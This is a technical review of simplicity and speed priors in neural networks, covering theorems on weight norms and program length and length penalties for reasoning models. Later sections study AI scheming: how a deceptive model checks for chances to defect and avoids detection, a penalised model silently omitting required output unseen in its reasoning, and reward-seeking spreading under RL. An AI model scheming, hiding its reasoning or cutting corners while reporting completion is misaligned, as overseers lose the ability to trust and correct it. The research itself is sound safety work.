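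A function that is complex by a measure of variation can still have a short description. Adding two numbers modulo 27 takes a one-line program, but the function counts as complex because its output drops from 26 to 0 at a single step. Teney and colleagues optimised a single activation function across 22 arithmetic tasks of this kind and reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. This indicates that ReLU networks favour smooth functions even where a shorter program gives the right answers, so for tasks with programs this short, the result is not evidence against a simplicity prior.

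A simple solution can also be the wrong one. In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a colour photograph, and during training either half was enough to identify the class. ReLU networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the digits no longer matched the classes, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing. Networks with other activation functions relied more on the photographs, but with enough training they still came to rely mainly on the digits.

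Relying on the digits is like using the adder that handles only short carries, since each takes little computation and fits the training data but fails elsewhere. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved. One of its methods first trains a deliberately small network. If that network does well on a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

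### Comparing the networks' bias with Solomonoff's prior

Mingard and colleagues call Lempel-Ziv complexity a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest that the formal theory of Solomonoff's prior might help explain why networks generalise. In *Solomonoff Induction* (March 2026), Sterkenburg accepts that their findings are interesting but objects to treating the networks' bias as a stand-in for a universal prior.

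He first points out that, for any computable method of prediction, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. Saying that a network approximates the prior therefore gives no information about how it will generalise.

He also argues that no computable approximation keeps the universal guarantee that makes Solomonoff's prior special. A network can therefore predict well only if its particular bias matches the data.

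The objection does not affect the experiments. The prior that Mingard and colleagues measured still predicts which functions training finds, whatever its relation to Solomonoff's. In their defence, they also call the connection only a direction to explore. Musat's preliminary analysis gives a further reason for caution. He thinks common random distributions of weights, such as the Gaussian, are unlikely to reproduce the universal prior, even for networks that can repeat their layers and so run any program.

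Sterkenburg recommends asking instead which kinds of data suit the networks' bias. Teney and colleagues' experiments suggest that the answer can vary even among tabular datasets. On some, the most accurate networks computed simple functions and ReLU did well, while on others the best results came from much more complex functions.

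## Proofs that small weights mean small circuits or short programs, 2025 and 2026

The grokking experiments showed that weight decay can lead a network to replace memorisation with a general rule, but they did not show what kind of rule small weights favour. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proved results about this for several kinds of network. Small weights correspond to short logical formulas in two-layer networks, roughly to small circuits in deep networks, and to short programs in networks that can repeat the same layer without limit.

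### Two layers and the length of a formula

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) matches a simple kind of two-layer network with formulas that are an OR of ANDs. In the first layer, each hidden unit checks one condition, such as "a is 1 and b is 0". The unit's weight is 1 for an input that must be 1, −1 for an input that must be 0, and 0 for an input that doesn't matter. The second layer outputs 1 if at least one condition holds, and a final switch can reverse the answer.

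Each non-zero weight in the first layer adds 1 to the sum of squared weights and one mention of an input to the formula. The smallest possible sum for a function therefore equals the number of mentions in its shortest formula of this kind. OR needs two mentions ("a is 1, or b is 1"), while XOR needs four ("a is 1 and b is 0, or a is 0 and b is 1"). If the data don't specify the output for (1,1), the smallest weights that fit compute OR.

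Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, which includes this work, derives how weight decay changes the prior. A penalty of strength λ multiplies each function's prior weight by about e^(−λL), where L is the length of the function's shortest formula. With λ = 0.01, if one function's shortest formula is 100 mentions longer than another's, the penalty reduces its prior weight relative to the other's by almost two thirds. The derivation assumes that the networks with the smallest weights dominate each function's total prior weight.

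The experiments trained networks with seven inputs on parities of different numbers of bits. With weight decay, the networks learned the parity of four bits perfectly and found its shortest formula, which has eight conditions on four inputs each. Weight decay did not help with parities of more than four bits. On the parity of all seven bits, more training data made the networks less accurate on new inputs.

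That parity has a small circuit but only very long formulas of this kind, so preferring short formulas is quite different from preferring small circuits. The main training method in the experiments proposed random changes to the weights and usually rejected those that increased the error. The experiments did not use ordinary gradient descent, which needs weights that can change gradually.

### Counting gates for approximate answers

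Deep networks usually work with real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Jacot defines C(f, ε) as the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes f to within an error of ε. The circuit reads the input in binary and gives its answer in binary, and the error is a root mean square over the inputs. The number of gates grows as ε shrinks, and a rate γ limits how fast:

C(f, ε) ≤ (A/ε)^γ for every ε

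With γ = 4, halving the error takes up to 16 times as many gates. For a given γ, the smallest A that satisfies the inequality measures how hard f is to compute.

Jacot's main result is that the functions whose A is below a fixed bound form a nearly convex set if γ is above 2. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Here an average can have a larger A than the functions being averaged, but only by a factor that depends on γ and not on the number of functions.

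This is surprising because computing an average seems to require computing every function in it. Suppose f is the average of a million functions, each with A = 1 and γ = 4, and the allowed error is about 2^(−10). Each function may need 2^40 gates, so separate circuits for all of them could need a million times as many.

Jacot avoids this with multilevel Monte Carlo, which splits each function into a rough approximation and a series of finer corrections. The correction at level k takes up to 2^(4k) gates but changes the answer by only about 2^(−k). A random sample of the functions is enough to estimate the average correction at each level, and smaller corrections need smaller samples. Ignoring constant factors, one function is enough at level 10, eight at level 9 and 64 at level 8. These levels take 2^40, 2^39 and 2^38 gates, and the total for all levels is less than 2^41. Averaging a million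 functions therefore takes about twice as many gates as computing one.

The method depends on γ because the number of gates at level k is proportional to 2^((γ−2)k/2). When γ is above 2, most of the gates are at the finest level, where the sample is small. When γ is below 2, most are at the rough levels, where the large samples need more gates than a single function would. Jacot calls functions with γ above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo".

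To argue that this range matters in practice, Jacot proves that the squared error on new cases falls at least as fast as about N^(−2/(2+γ)) with N training examples. He does this by counting circuits, as in the Occam bound. In measurements on large language models, the error falls as N^(−0.095), which would make γ about 19 by this formula (Jacot gives 18). This estimate treats an upper limit on the error as the error itself, so it only suggests that γ is above 2.

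### Why convexity helps with optimisation

Suppose a learner wants the function in a convex set with the smallest squared error. Moving in a straight line from any function in the set towards the best one stays in the set and keeps reducing the error, so a method that only makes small improvements can't get stuck at a poor solution. Boolean circuits have no such path between them, because there is nothing halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate.

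Convexity does not remove the need to search. Jacot shows that a learner could build its function as a weighted sum of standard pieces, each based on one circuit, by adding one piece at a time. Finding the next piece could still require trying every circuit up to some size. This method helps most when the target is a sum of small circuits that the learner can find separately. With 20 inputs, there are up to about 10^74 circuits of 20 gates but up to 10^1,032 circuits of 200 gates, so finding ten small circuits one by one is far easier than finding one large circuit, though still infeasible by trial and error.

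Neural networks may avoid this search because their weights can change gradually. Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

### From small weights to few gates and back

Jacot measures the size of a network's weights by a weighted sum. In its simplest form, it is

R = Σ |w| × s, over all weights w

Here s is how strongly the output changes in response to a small change in w. A large weight adds little to R if the output hardly depends on it.

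A small R implies that most connections can be removed. Jacot multiplies each weight by a random number that averages 1 but is often 0, and a 0 removes the connection. The random errors partly cancel. If connections with a larger |w| × s are more likely to be kept, about (R/ε)² of them are enough to keep the error near ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Each remaining connection needs only a modest number of gates, so the pruned network becomes a circuit of about (R/ε)² gates. The full proof uses a more complicated version of R that also controls how errors spread from layer to layer.

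The construction in the other direction turns circuits into a network. It represents true and false as 1 and −1, so that AND becomes the smaller of two numbers, OR the larger, and NOT a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each operation. None amplifies a change in its inputs, so errors don't grow with depth and R stays roughly proportional to the number of gates. The circuit gives answers only at the points of a grid, and more units blend the answers at neighbouring points into a continuous function.

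This construction also penalises depth, but less heavily. It multiplies the gate count by the square root of the number of layers, so a circuit with 100 equal layers counts as if it had ten times as many gates. Jacot thinks this penalty is probably an artefact of the proof.

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, regardless of how much each weight affects the output. This sum differs from R, so Jacot's theorem does not show that standard training favours small circuits, even if training finds the best solution to its own objective.

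### The squared gap

The two directions don't match exactly. A circuit of s gates becomes a network with an R of about s, but pruning that network may leave about s² gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of at most about a million gates.

That guarantee is too weak to rule out memorisation. In the earlier example with 20-bit inputs, a general rule took 1,000 gates and a table of 1,000 stored inputs took 20,019, both well below a million. Minimising R might still favour the rule, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

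Jacot suspects that the full gap affects only functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For a chain of smooth steps, each with ten inputs and two derivatives, the best possible γ is 5. Known results guarantee a γ of 6.5 for the network, whereas squaring the number of gates would give 10.

The theorem also requires the function to change gradually, because a small R limits how abruptly the output can change. A very small circuit can compute a rule that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but no network with a small R can match that rule closely near the jump. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks do badly on tabular data with sharp boundaries.

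### What remains unproved about gradient descent

R is convex in the functions that networks compute, but not in the weights, which are what gradient descent changes. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their functions. Jacot reports early signs that the convexity may still remove barriers between good and bad settings of the weights. Gradient descent would then have to escape saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions lead down. Jacot expects each escape to add roughly one new sub-circuit, but has not proved it.

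Even a loss landscape without barriers would not guarantee fast learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that, in a polynomial number of steps, gradient descent cannot learn every function that fairly small ReLU networks can compute. The hard cases are parities of an unknown group of input bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so a nearly correct guess about the group does no better than a completely wrong one.

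These targets all have small circuits, but gradient descent can fail to find them. The result concerns the worst case, and most targets may still be easy. Because the minimum circuit size problem is hard, it is also unlikely that any fast training method always finds a circuit close to the smallest.

### Loops and the length of a program

Musat proves a closer match for the looped Transformer, a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. The Transformer is the design behind most language models. In the looped version, every pass uses the same weights and adds one position of memory. All weights are multiples of a fixed number δ and stay within fixed limits. Such a network can run any program, given enough passes.

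The theorem measures the sum of squared weights in units of δ², so that a weight of δ counts as one unit. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest possible norm of a network that computes it satisfies

smallest norm ≈ K / log₂ K

The ratio between the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If K is one million bits, log₂ K is about 20 and the formula gives about 50,000 units.

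The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. If a weight has only a few possible values, recording its value takes a few bits, but recording its position in a large matrix takes many more. Musat describes a network with N non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight. The network is then a program of about N log₂ N bits, so a small norm implies a short program.

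For the other direction, he stores a program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in one matrix. Two counters move through the rows and columns, and a small reading mechanism copies the entries into memory one at a time. Another fixed set of weights then runs the program by simulating a universal Turing machine. The reading and running mechanisms need so few weights that they are negligible in the limit.

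The formula is only a rough guide at realistic sizes. For a program of one million bits, the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 non-zero entries, over seven times the 50,000 given by the formula. Even at ten trillion bits, it has about twice the formula's number. A better choice of matrix size would reduce the excess for shorter programs, but the proof only requires the excess to disappear as programs get longer.

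Musat also shows that minimising the loss plus a weight penalty compresses data about as well as choosing the best single hypothesis under Solomonoff's prior. The penalty must have the right strength. For example, if the best program and the data encoded with it together take a million bits, each unit of norm must count as about 20 bits. Training must also find the best solution overall, and the theorem does not cover how training proceeds.

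### The best network and the typical network

The smallest norm can match the shortest program without random networks behaving like random programs. Musat considers larger and larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If that number stays bounded, almost no networks ever output anything.

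Giving each function a weight of 2^(−norm) does not work either, because the weights sum to infinity. The number of functions with a norm of about N grows roughly as N^N, which is faster than c^N for any constant c. The prior 2^(−s), where s is the number of gates, has the same problem. The theorem therefore concerns the single best network and does not give a distribution over all networks. Musat leaves open whether some other way of drawing the weights and the network's size would come closer to Solomonoff's prior.

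### How loops change the charge for time

A network without loops needs separate weights for each step of a calculation, so its norm tends to grow with the length of the calculation, whereas a looped network can reuse one set of weights for every step. It can therefore add longer numbers just by making more passes. In Musat's construction, merely reading out a one-million-bit program takes about 6.3 million passes, none of which adds to the norm.

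Of the three programs compared under Kt, a penalty on gates favours the stored table C, while a looped network with unlimited passes favours the short but slow program A, if the theorem is a fair guide for programs this short. Because of the squared gap, a small R does not guarantee that C ranks ahead of the faster rule B. The square of C's 10,000 gates is 100 million, which is larger than B's 21 million.

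A network's architecture therefore helps determine which prior its weight penalty imposes. Real looped networks also stop after a limited number of passes, which excludes slow programs but does not favour faster ones among those that finish in time. Musat leaves networks with time limits to future work.

### Training Transformers to have short descriptions

Developers can penalise description length directly instead of relying on a weight norm. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) add the bits needed to describe a Transformer to the bits needed to describe the training answers given that Transformer. Counting a fixed number of bits per weight would make any large network look complex, even if it computed something simple. They prove that better measures exist. As the network's time and memory limits grow, the smallest total under such a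 measure comes within a constant of the best that any method of this kind can achieve, whatever the data.

In their proof, most of the weights act as an interpreter, and the program is held in a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Only the program's length then varies from task to task. Sharing weights between layers is important here too. With sharing and efficient coding of the other weights, a z-bit program takes about z bits to describe, plus the logarithm of the memory limit. Without sharing or efficient coding, the upper limit on the description's length grows in proportion to the number of layers, and so to the time allowed.

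Shaw and colleagues replace each weight with a probability distribution, which makes the measure change smoothly so that gradient descent can minimise it during training. A weight takes few bits if its distribution is close to one shared by many weights, so the measure favours weights that cluster around a few values. A weight that does not affect the answers can keep the shared distribution and take no bits.

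They tested it on parity, using longer sequences to check whether the networks had learned the general rule. For comparison, they set one network's weights by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into Transformers.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
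| Random | Short description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The new objective strongly favours the right solution, whose description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights. Standard training still failed to find that solution, so the problem, at least on this task, is the search. The trained network did little better on new lengths than one trained without the new objective.

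To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues studied a smaller network that only had to copy its input. Training from random weights again failed to find the short solution. The shared distribution had collapsed into a single cluster, whereas the hand-set solution used several narrow ones. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for other measures of description length that are easier to minimise.

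## Charging reasoning models for the length of their reasoning, 2025 and 2026

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it answers. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes another pass through the network. The number of tokens therefore measures the model's running time, which varies from one input to the next, unlike that of a standard network. Developers pay for every pass, and many train their models to use fewer.

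Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to penalise long reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The simplest score, or reward, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers.

A length penalty changes what counts as a good answer, so a model can gain reward by becoming briefer and less accurate. This makes it different from a prior over models that fit the data equally well. The penalty also applies to the computation in each answer, not the size of the model, so a network with a trillion weights incurs little penalty if it answers in ten tokens. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research draws a similar distinction in its behavioural selection model. The model explains an AI system's habits of thought partly by the selection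 they bring about, which a length penalty changes, and partly by "implicit priors" over those habits.

A penalty proportional to the number of tokens also grows differently from Levin's Kt. Kt increases by the same amount each time the running time doubles, but the token penalty increases ten times as much from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens as from 1,000 to 2,000.

### A penalty that rewards giving up

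Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, examine the penalty that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi model. It compares the answers to one prompt with each other. If the shortest has l_min tokens and the longest l_max, a correct answer of l tokens receives an extra reward proportional to

0.5 − (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

A wrong answer receives the same amount if that amount is negative, and zero otherwise. Suppose four answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. If all are correct, the formula gives 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. If all are wrong, it gives 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, so a model that cannot yet solve the problem still scores higher by avoiding the longest attempt.

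When Yuan and colleagues applied this penalty from the start of training, the answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell. Moonshot had added the penalty only after a first stage of ordinary training. Adding it late shortens the final answers but does not reduce the number of tokens the model writes during the first stage.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Short-RL, penalises only correct answers that are longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin (200 tokens for logic puzzles). It also switches the penalty off whenever accuracy drops too far below its best level so far. They compared it with Moonshot's two-stage method and two other penalties, "Efficient", which scales the reward for correct answers according to length, and "ThinkPrune", which penalises correct answers beyond a length limit.

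| Method | Tokens per logic answer | Logic accuracy | Tokens per maths answer | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,632 | 79% | 3,072 | 47.2% |
| Moonshot's, in a later stage | 763 | 82% | 1,678 | 46.8% |
| Efficient | 843 | 68% | 1,537 | 35.5% |
| ThinkPrune | 793 | 76% | 1,621 | 45.8% |
| Short-RL | 535 | 93% | 1,700 | 48.0% |

On the logic puzzles, Short-RL shortened the final answers by 80% and raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy because models sometimes repeat steps or check needlessly. The maths figures average five tests and come from one of three training set-ups. Answers became 45% shorter, but the gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, since most of it comes from one extra problem solved on a 30-problem competition paper.

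### Shorter answers on other tasks

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, mostly used a simpler rule, which gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics, and its answers quickly shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Their length then barely changed, but accuracy kept changing and in some cases recovered.

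How well a length penalty appears to work depends on how many tokens the model may write in the test. Moonshot's penalty did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, where a wordy model runs out of tokens before it finishes. With a limit of 32,000, the penalty made the model worse at solving problems that need long reasoning.

Although every training prompt was mathematical, answers on a coding test became shorter in much the same way, and Moonshot's penalty again did best under the tightest limit. The model had therefore learned to write less in general, not just on the kinds of problem it was trained on.

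The choice of training problems also mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained a model only on prompts it solved at most half the time, its answers shortened too early and its accuracy fell sharply. Training on easier prompts was stable, and the resulting model did about as well on hard competition problems as one trained on the full set.

Another experiment ignored all wrong answers instead of giving them a reward of 0. Short correct answers earned 1 and long correct answers earned 0, but nothing discouraged short wrong ones. After about 400 training steps, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely. A pure speed prior has a similar flaw, but it chooses only among models that fit the training data, whereas this reward let the model get training problems wrong. Short-RL avoids the problem because it still gives wrong answers a reward of 0, even though it doesn't apply the length penalty to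 them.

### Side effects on honesty and effort

A model's written reasoning is useful for supervision only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a penalty on length might encourage the model to leave out the revealing parts. In early 2026, two researchers tested this in a study posted on an online forum. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on about 2,400 mathematics problems with the reward

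accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average correct answer to the same prompt. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.8 and a very long one about 0.6, so any correct answer gets more than a wrong one. The strongest training reduced the model's output to about 15% of its original length. In the runs the researchers checked on recent competition problems, accuracy stayed about the same.

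To measure faithfulness, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When the model switched to that option, they counted its reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason for the choice. In three models from different developers, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty, roughly in proportion to how much shorter the answers to mathematics problems had become.

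The increase in faithfulness may be partly because shorter answers were already more faithful before training. But answers of the same length also became more faithful after training, and at the strongest penalty the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The researchers did not find out what caused the rest.

Arora and Zanette, who had introduced a penalty of this form, reported the opposite result. They searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so they also counted answers as faithful when the model mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it. When the forum researchers applied their own stricter definition to Arora and Zanette's models, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what counts as faithful reasoning, and a model that mentions a hint, denies relying on it and then follows it is a poor example.

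The penalised models also took more shortcuts. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text containing only one. Its accuracy fell from 94% before training to 84% afterwards, though with 100 attempts for each model, the gap could be partly chance. Before training, the model checked word by word, but in half of the failures after training it checked only paragraph by paragraph. When asked to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

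Another task was to turn one method of a program, a named block of code, into a separate function. The most heavily penalised model wrote the function correctly but often stopped where the old method had been, leaving out the rest of the program, which only needed copying, even though the instructions asked for all of it. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part needed a change, the model continued and its accuracy recovered fully.

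An automated check found no sign of this decision in the written reasoning. This is a warning for anyone planning to supervise models by reading their reasoning, although the hint experiment is encouraging. The study used only small models, so it is unclear how far either result applies to larger ones.

### Kt with a language model as the machine

Developers choose how heavily a length penalty weighs reasoning against other factors, so the rate is not fixed. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) instead uses Levin's rate of one bit per doubling of running time to measure how much a prompt contributes to a model's output, such as a proof or a program.

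The language model replaces the universal Turing machine. Suppose it has read a prompt y and written the first t tokens of its reasoning, H_t. Its probability of then producing the output z takes the place of program length, and the reasoning takes the place of running time:

Kt(z | y, H) = min over t of ( −log₂ P(z | y, H_t) + log₂ t )

More generally, t can be any agreed measure of the resources the reasoning uses. Since the reasoning varies from run to run, Pass takes the median over many runs, so a very lucky run does not affect the result.

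For example, suppose the best point to stop thinking without a hint is after 8,192 (2^13) tokens, when the chance of producing a certain proof is 2^(−20). The score is 20 + 13 = 33 bits. With a hint, the best point is after 1,024 (2^10) tokens, when the chance is 2^(−5), and the score is 5 + 10 = 15 bits. The hint is worth the difference, 18 bits.

This number also reflects the monetary cost of producing the proof. Without the hint, the model needs about 2^20 attempts at 8,192 tokens each. With the hint, it needs 32 attempts at 1,024 tokens each, so the proof costs about 262,000 (2^18) times as much without the hint. Levin search led to the same kind of product, but with the program's share of the search instead of the model's probability.

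Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute if one-way functions exist, but Pass's measure avoids this difficulty because it does not search over programs. The model outputs the probability of each next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the score for each stopping point in a run. The choice of reference machine is also no longer arbitrary, because the score measures what the prompt adds for a particular model. The result therefore applies only to that model.

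The measure can also count worthless information in a prompt as useful. If someone appends a long random string to a proof and supplies the same string in the prompt, the prompt appears to have saved hundreds or thousands of bits. Pass answers that the user has to specify which part of the output matters, for example by using a standard form that leaves out padding.

Pass does not propose the measure as a training penalty. If a developer used it as one, it would penalise long reasoning less than most of the penalties above do. Doubling the length of the reasoning would be worthwhile whenever it more than doubled the chance of the right output.

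### Carlsmith on the cost of scheming

In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returns to the question of whether the extra computation needed for deception counts against deceptive models. A deceptive model has to decide to cooperate and repeatedly check for a chance to stop. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, he adds, it needs more computation to avoid getting caught.

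According to Carlsmith, the people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to require little extra reasoning in absolute terms. They think an advanced model would easily see why it should cooperate for now and easily tell a real opportunity from a trap. Carlsmith finds the first claim plausible but the second less so. He compares the model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police control much of the information and keep staging false opportunities. A model that reasons too long about whether an opportunity is real will do its task worse, and one that waits too long to act may help its developers solve the problem of controlling it.

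Carlsmith makes his own rough comparison between the time a deceptive model spends deciding to cooperate and the storage it might save by having a simpler aim. If a network can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence and the decision takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the network's computation. Storing a concept such as honesty might take a millionth of the weights, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith guesses that the extra time outweighs the saved storage.

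The comparison depends on measuring both costs as percentages. Under Kt, a 0.1% increase in running time adds about 0.0014 bits. A millionth of a trillion weights is a million weights, which would take a million bits to store even at one bit each. Kt would therefore overwhelmingly favour the deceptive model, as it did in the choice between storing the training objective and rederiving it. Carlsmith doesn't show that training weighs a percentage of computation equally with a percentage of weights, and he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

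He also doubts that training is sensitive to such small differences. Larger effects, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or how early its developers stop training, could easily outweigh both. Like Hubinger, he notes that a model could save its conclusions and reuse them. But he adds that training might then keep the stored conclusion that the model should do well and remove the aim that had led to it, leaving a model that was no longer deceptive.

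### A prediction from 2025

A 2025 forum post applied Carlsmith's analysis to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers did not train its written reasoning to appear harmless. The post's author saw no scheming in such models' reasoning in ordinary training environments. He attributed this mainly to the human text from which the models first learned, rather than to the extra time that scheming would take, because reinforcement learning adds so little information that the reasoning stays close to what people write.

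One commenter objected that an OpenAI model had reasoned explicitly and at length about what its reward might be. The author replied that those examples came from environments designed to tempt a model into breaking rules.

The post proposed testing whether time matters by training a model to begin its reasoning with a short scheming passage, then giving it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, with a mild length penalty. The author was 75% confident that the passage would survive, because training is not strict enough to remove it and the model would rarely try leaving it out. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this experiment.

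A simple calculation supports the first reason. If the passage takes 50 tokens and the lengths of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, then under the forum study's formula with α = 0.4, the passage lowers the reward of an average correct answer by about 0.005. Improving accuracy by even one percentage point would raise the expected reward by more than that.

However, DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, divides each difference in reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same prompt. When all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so a mild penalty has the same effect as a severe one. The passage would still lower an answer's reward by only about 0.05 standard deviations, but training would apply this small pressure thousands of times.

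The second reason has more support from later work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. In each batch, its log-weight changes by

learning constant × π × A

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and A is their average advantage over the group. With the constant fitted to one training run, a related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

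If half of the answers omit the scheming passage, the answers that omit it have an average advantage of 0.025, and π × A is 0.0125. If only one in a thousand omits it, π × A is 0.00005, or 250 times smaller. If none omits it, training has nothing to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this pattern in small language models. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high reward and less common if they tended to accompany low reward, but a trait that never appeared could not change.

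Training can make a rare behaviour rarer even when that behaviour would help. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which a familiar key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. When the models tried both often enough, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap to the best possible play. But training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half when the models rarely tried it.

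In the experiment, the penalty could still remove the passage, because the model does not have to drop it all at once. Some answers will contain a slightly shorter version, and training can reinforce those answers. Wu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues measured large cuts, which show that a strong penalty can remove most of a model's text. But a length penalty applies only to what the model writes. If the model could do the same reasoning inside a single forward pass, the passage might disappear while the model remained just as deceptive.

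### Strategies that work on every task

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a general way to measure such pressures. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which features of training make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what will earn reward.

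Suppose training makes 10,000 updates, spread equally over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 chances of reinforcement, while a strategy that helps with all kinds gets 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the specialised habit gets only ten. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes search gaining an advantage over tuning in the same way.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which this advantage can make thinking about reward dominate even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and this threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

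Thinking about reward takes tokens, so a length penalty counts against it on every task. But if the thought takes 50 tokens and raises accuracy by more than a percentage point, the earlier arithmetic suggests a mild penalty will not stop it from spreading. Seeking reward also differs from deception, because a model can seek reward without having any aim beyond training. A model with information about the length penalty would have a reason to keep its thoughts about reward short.
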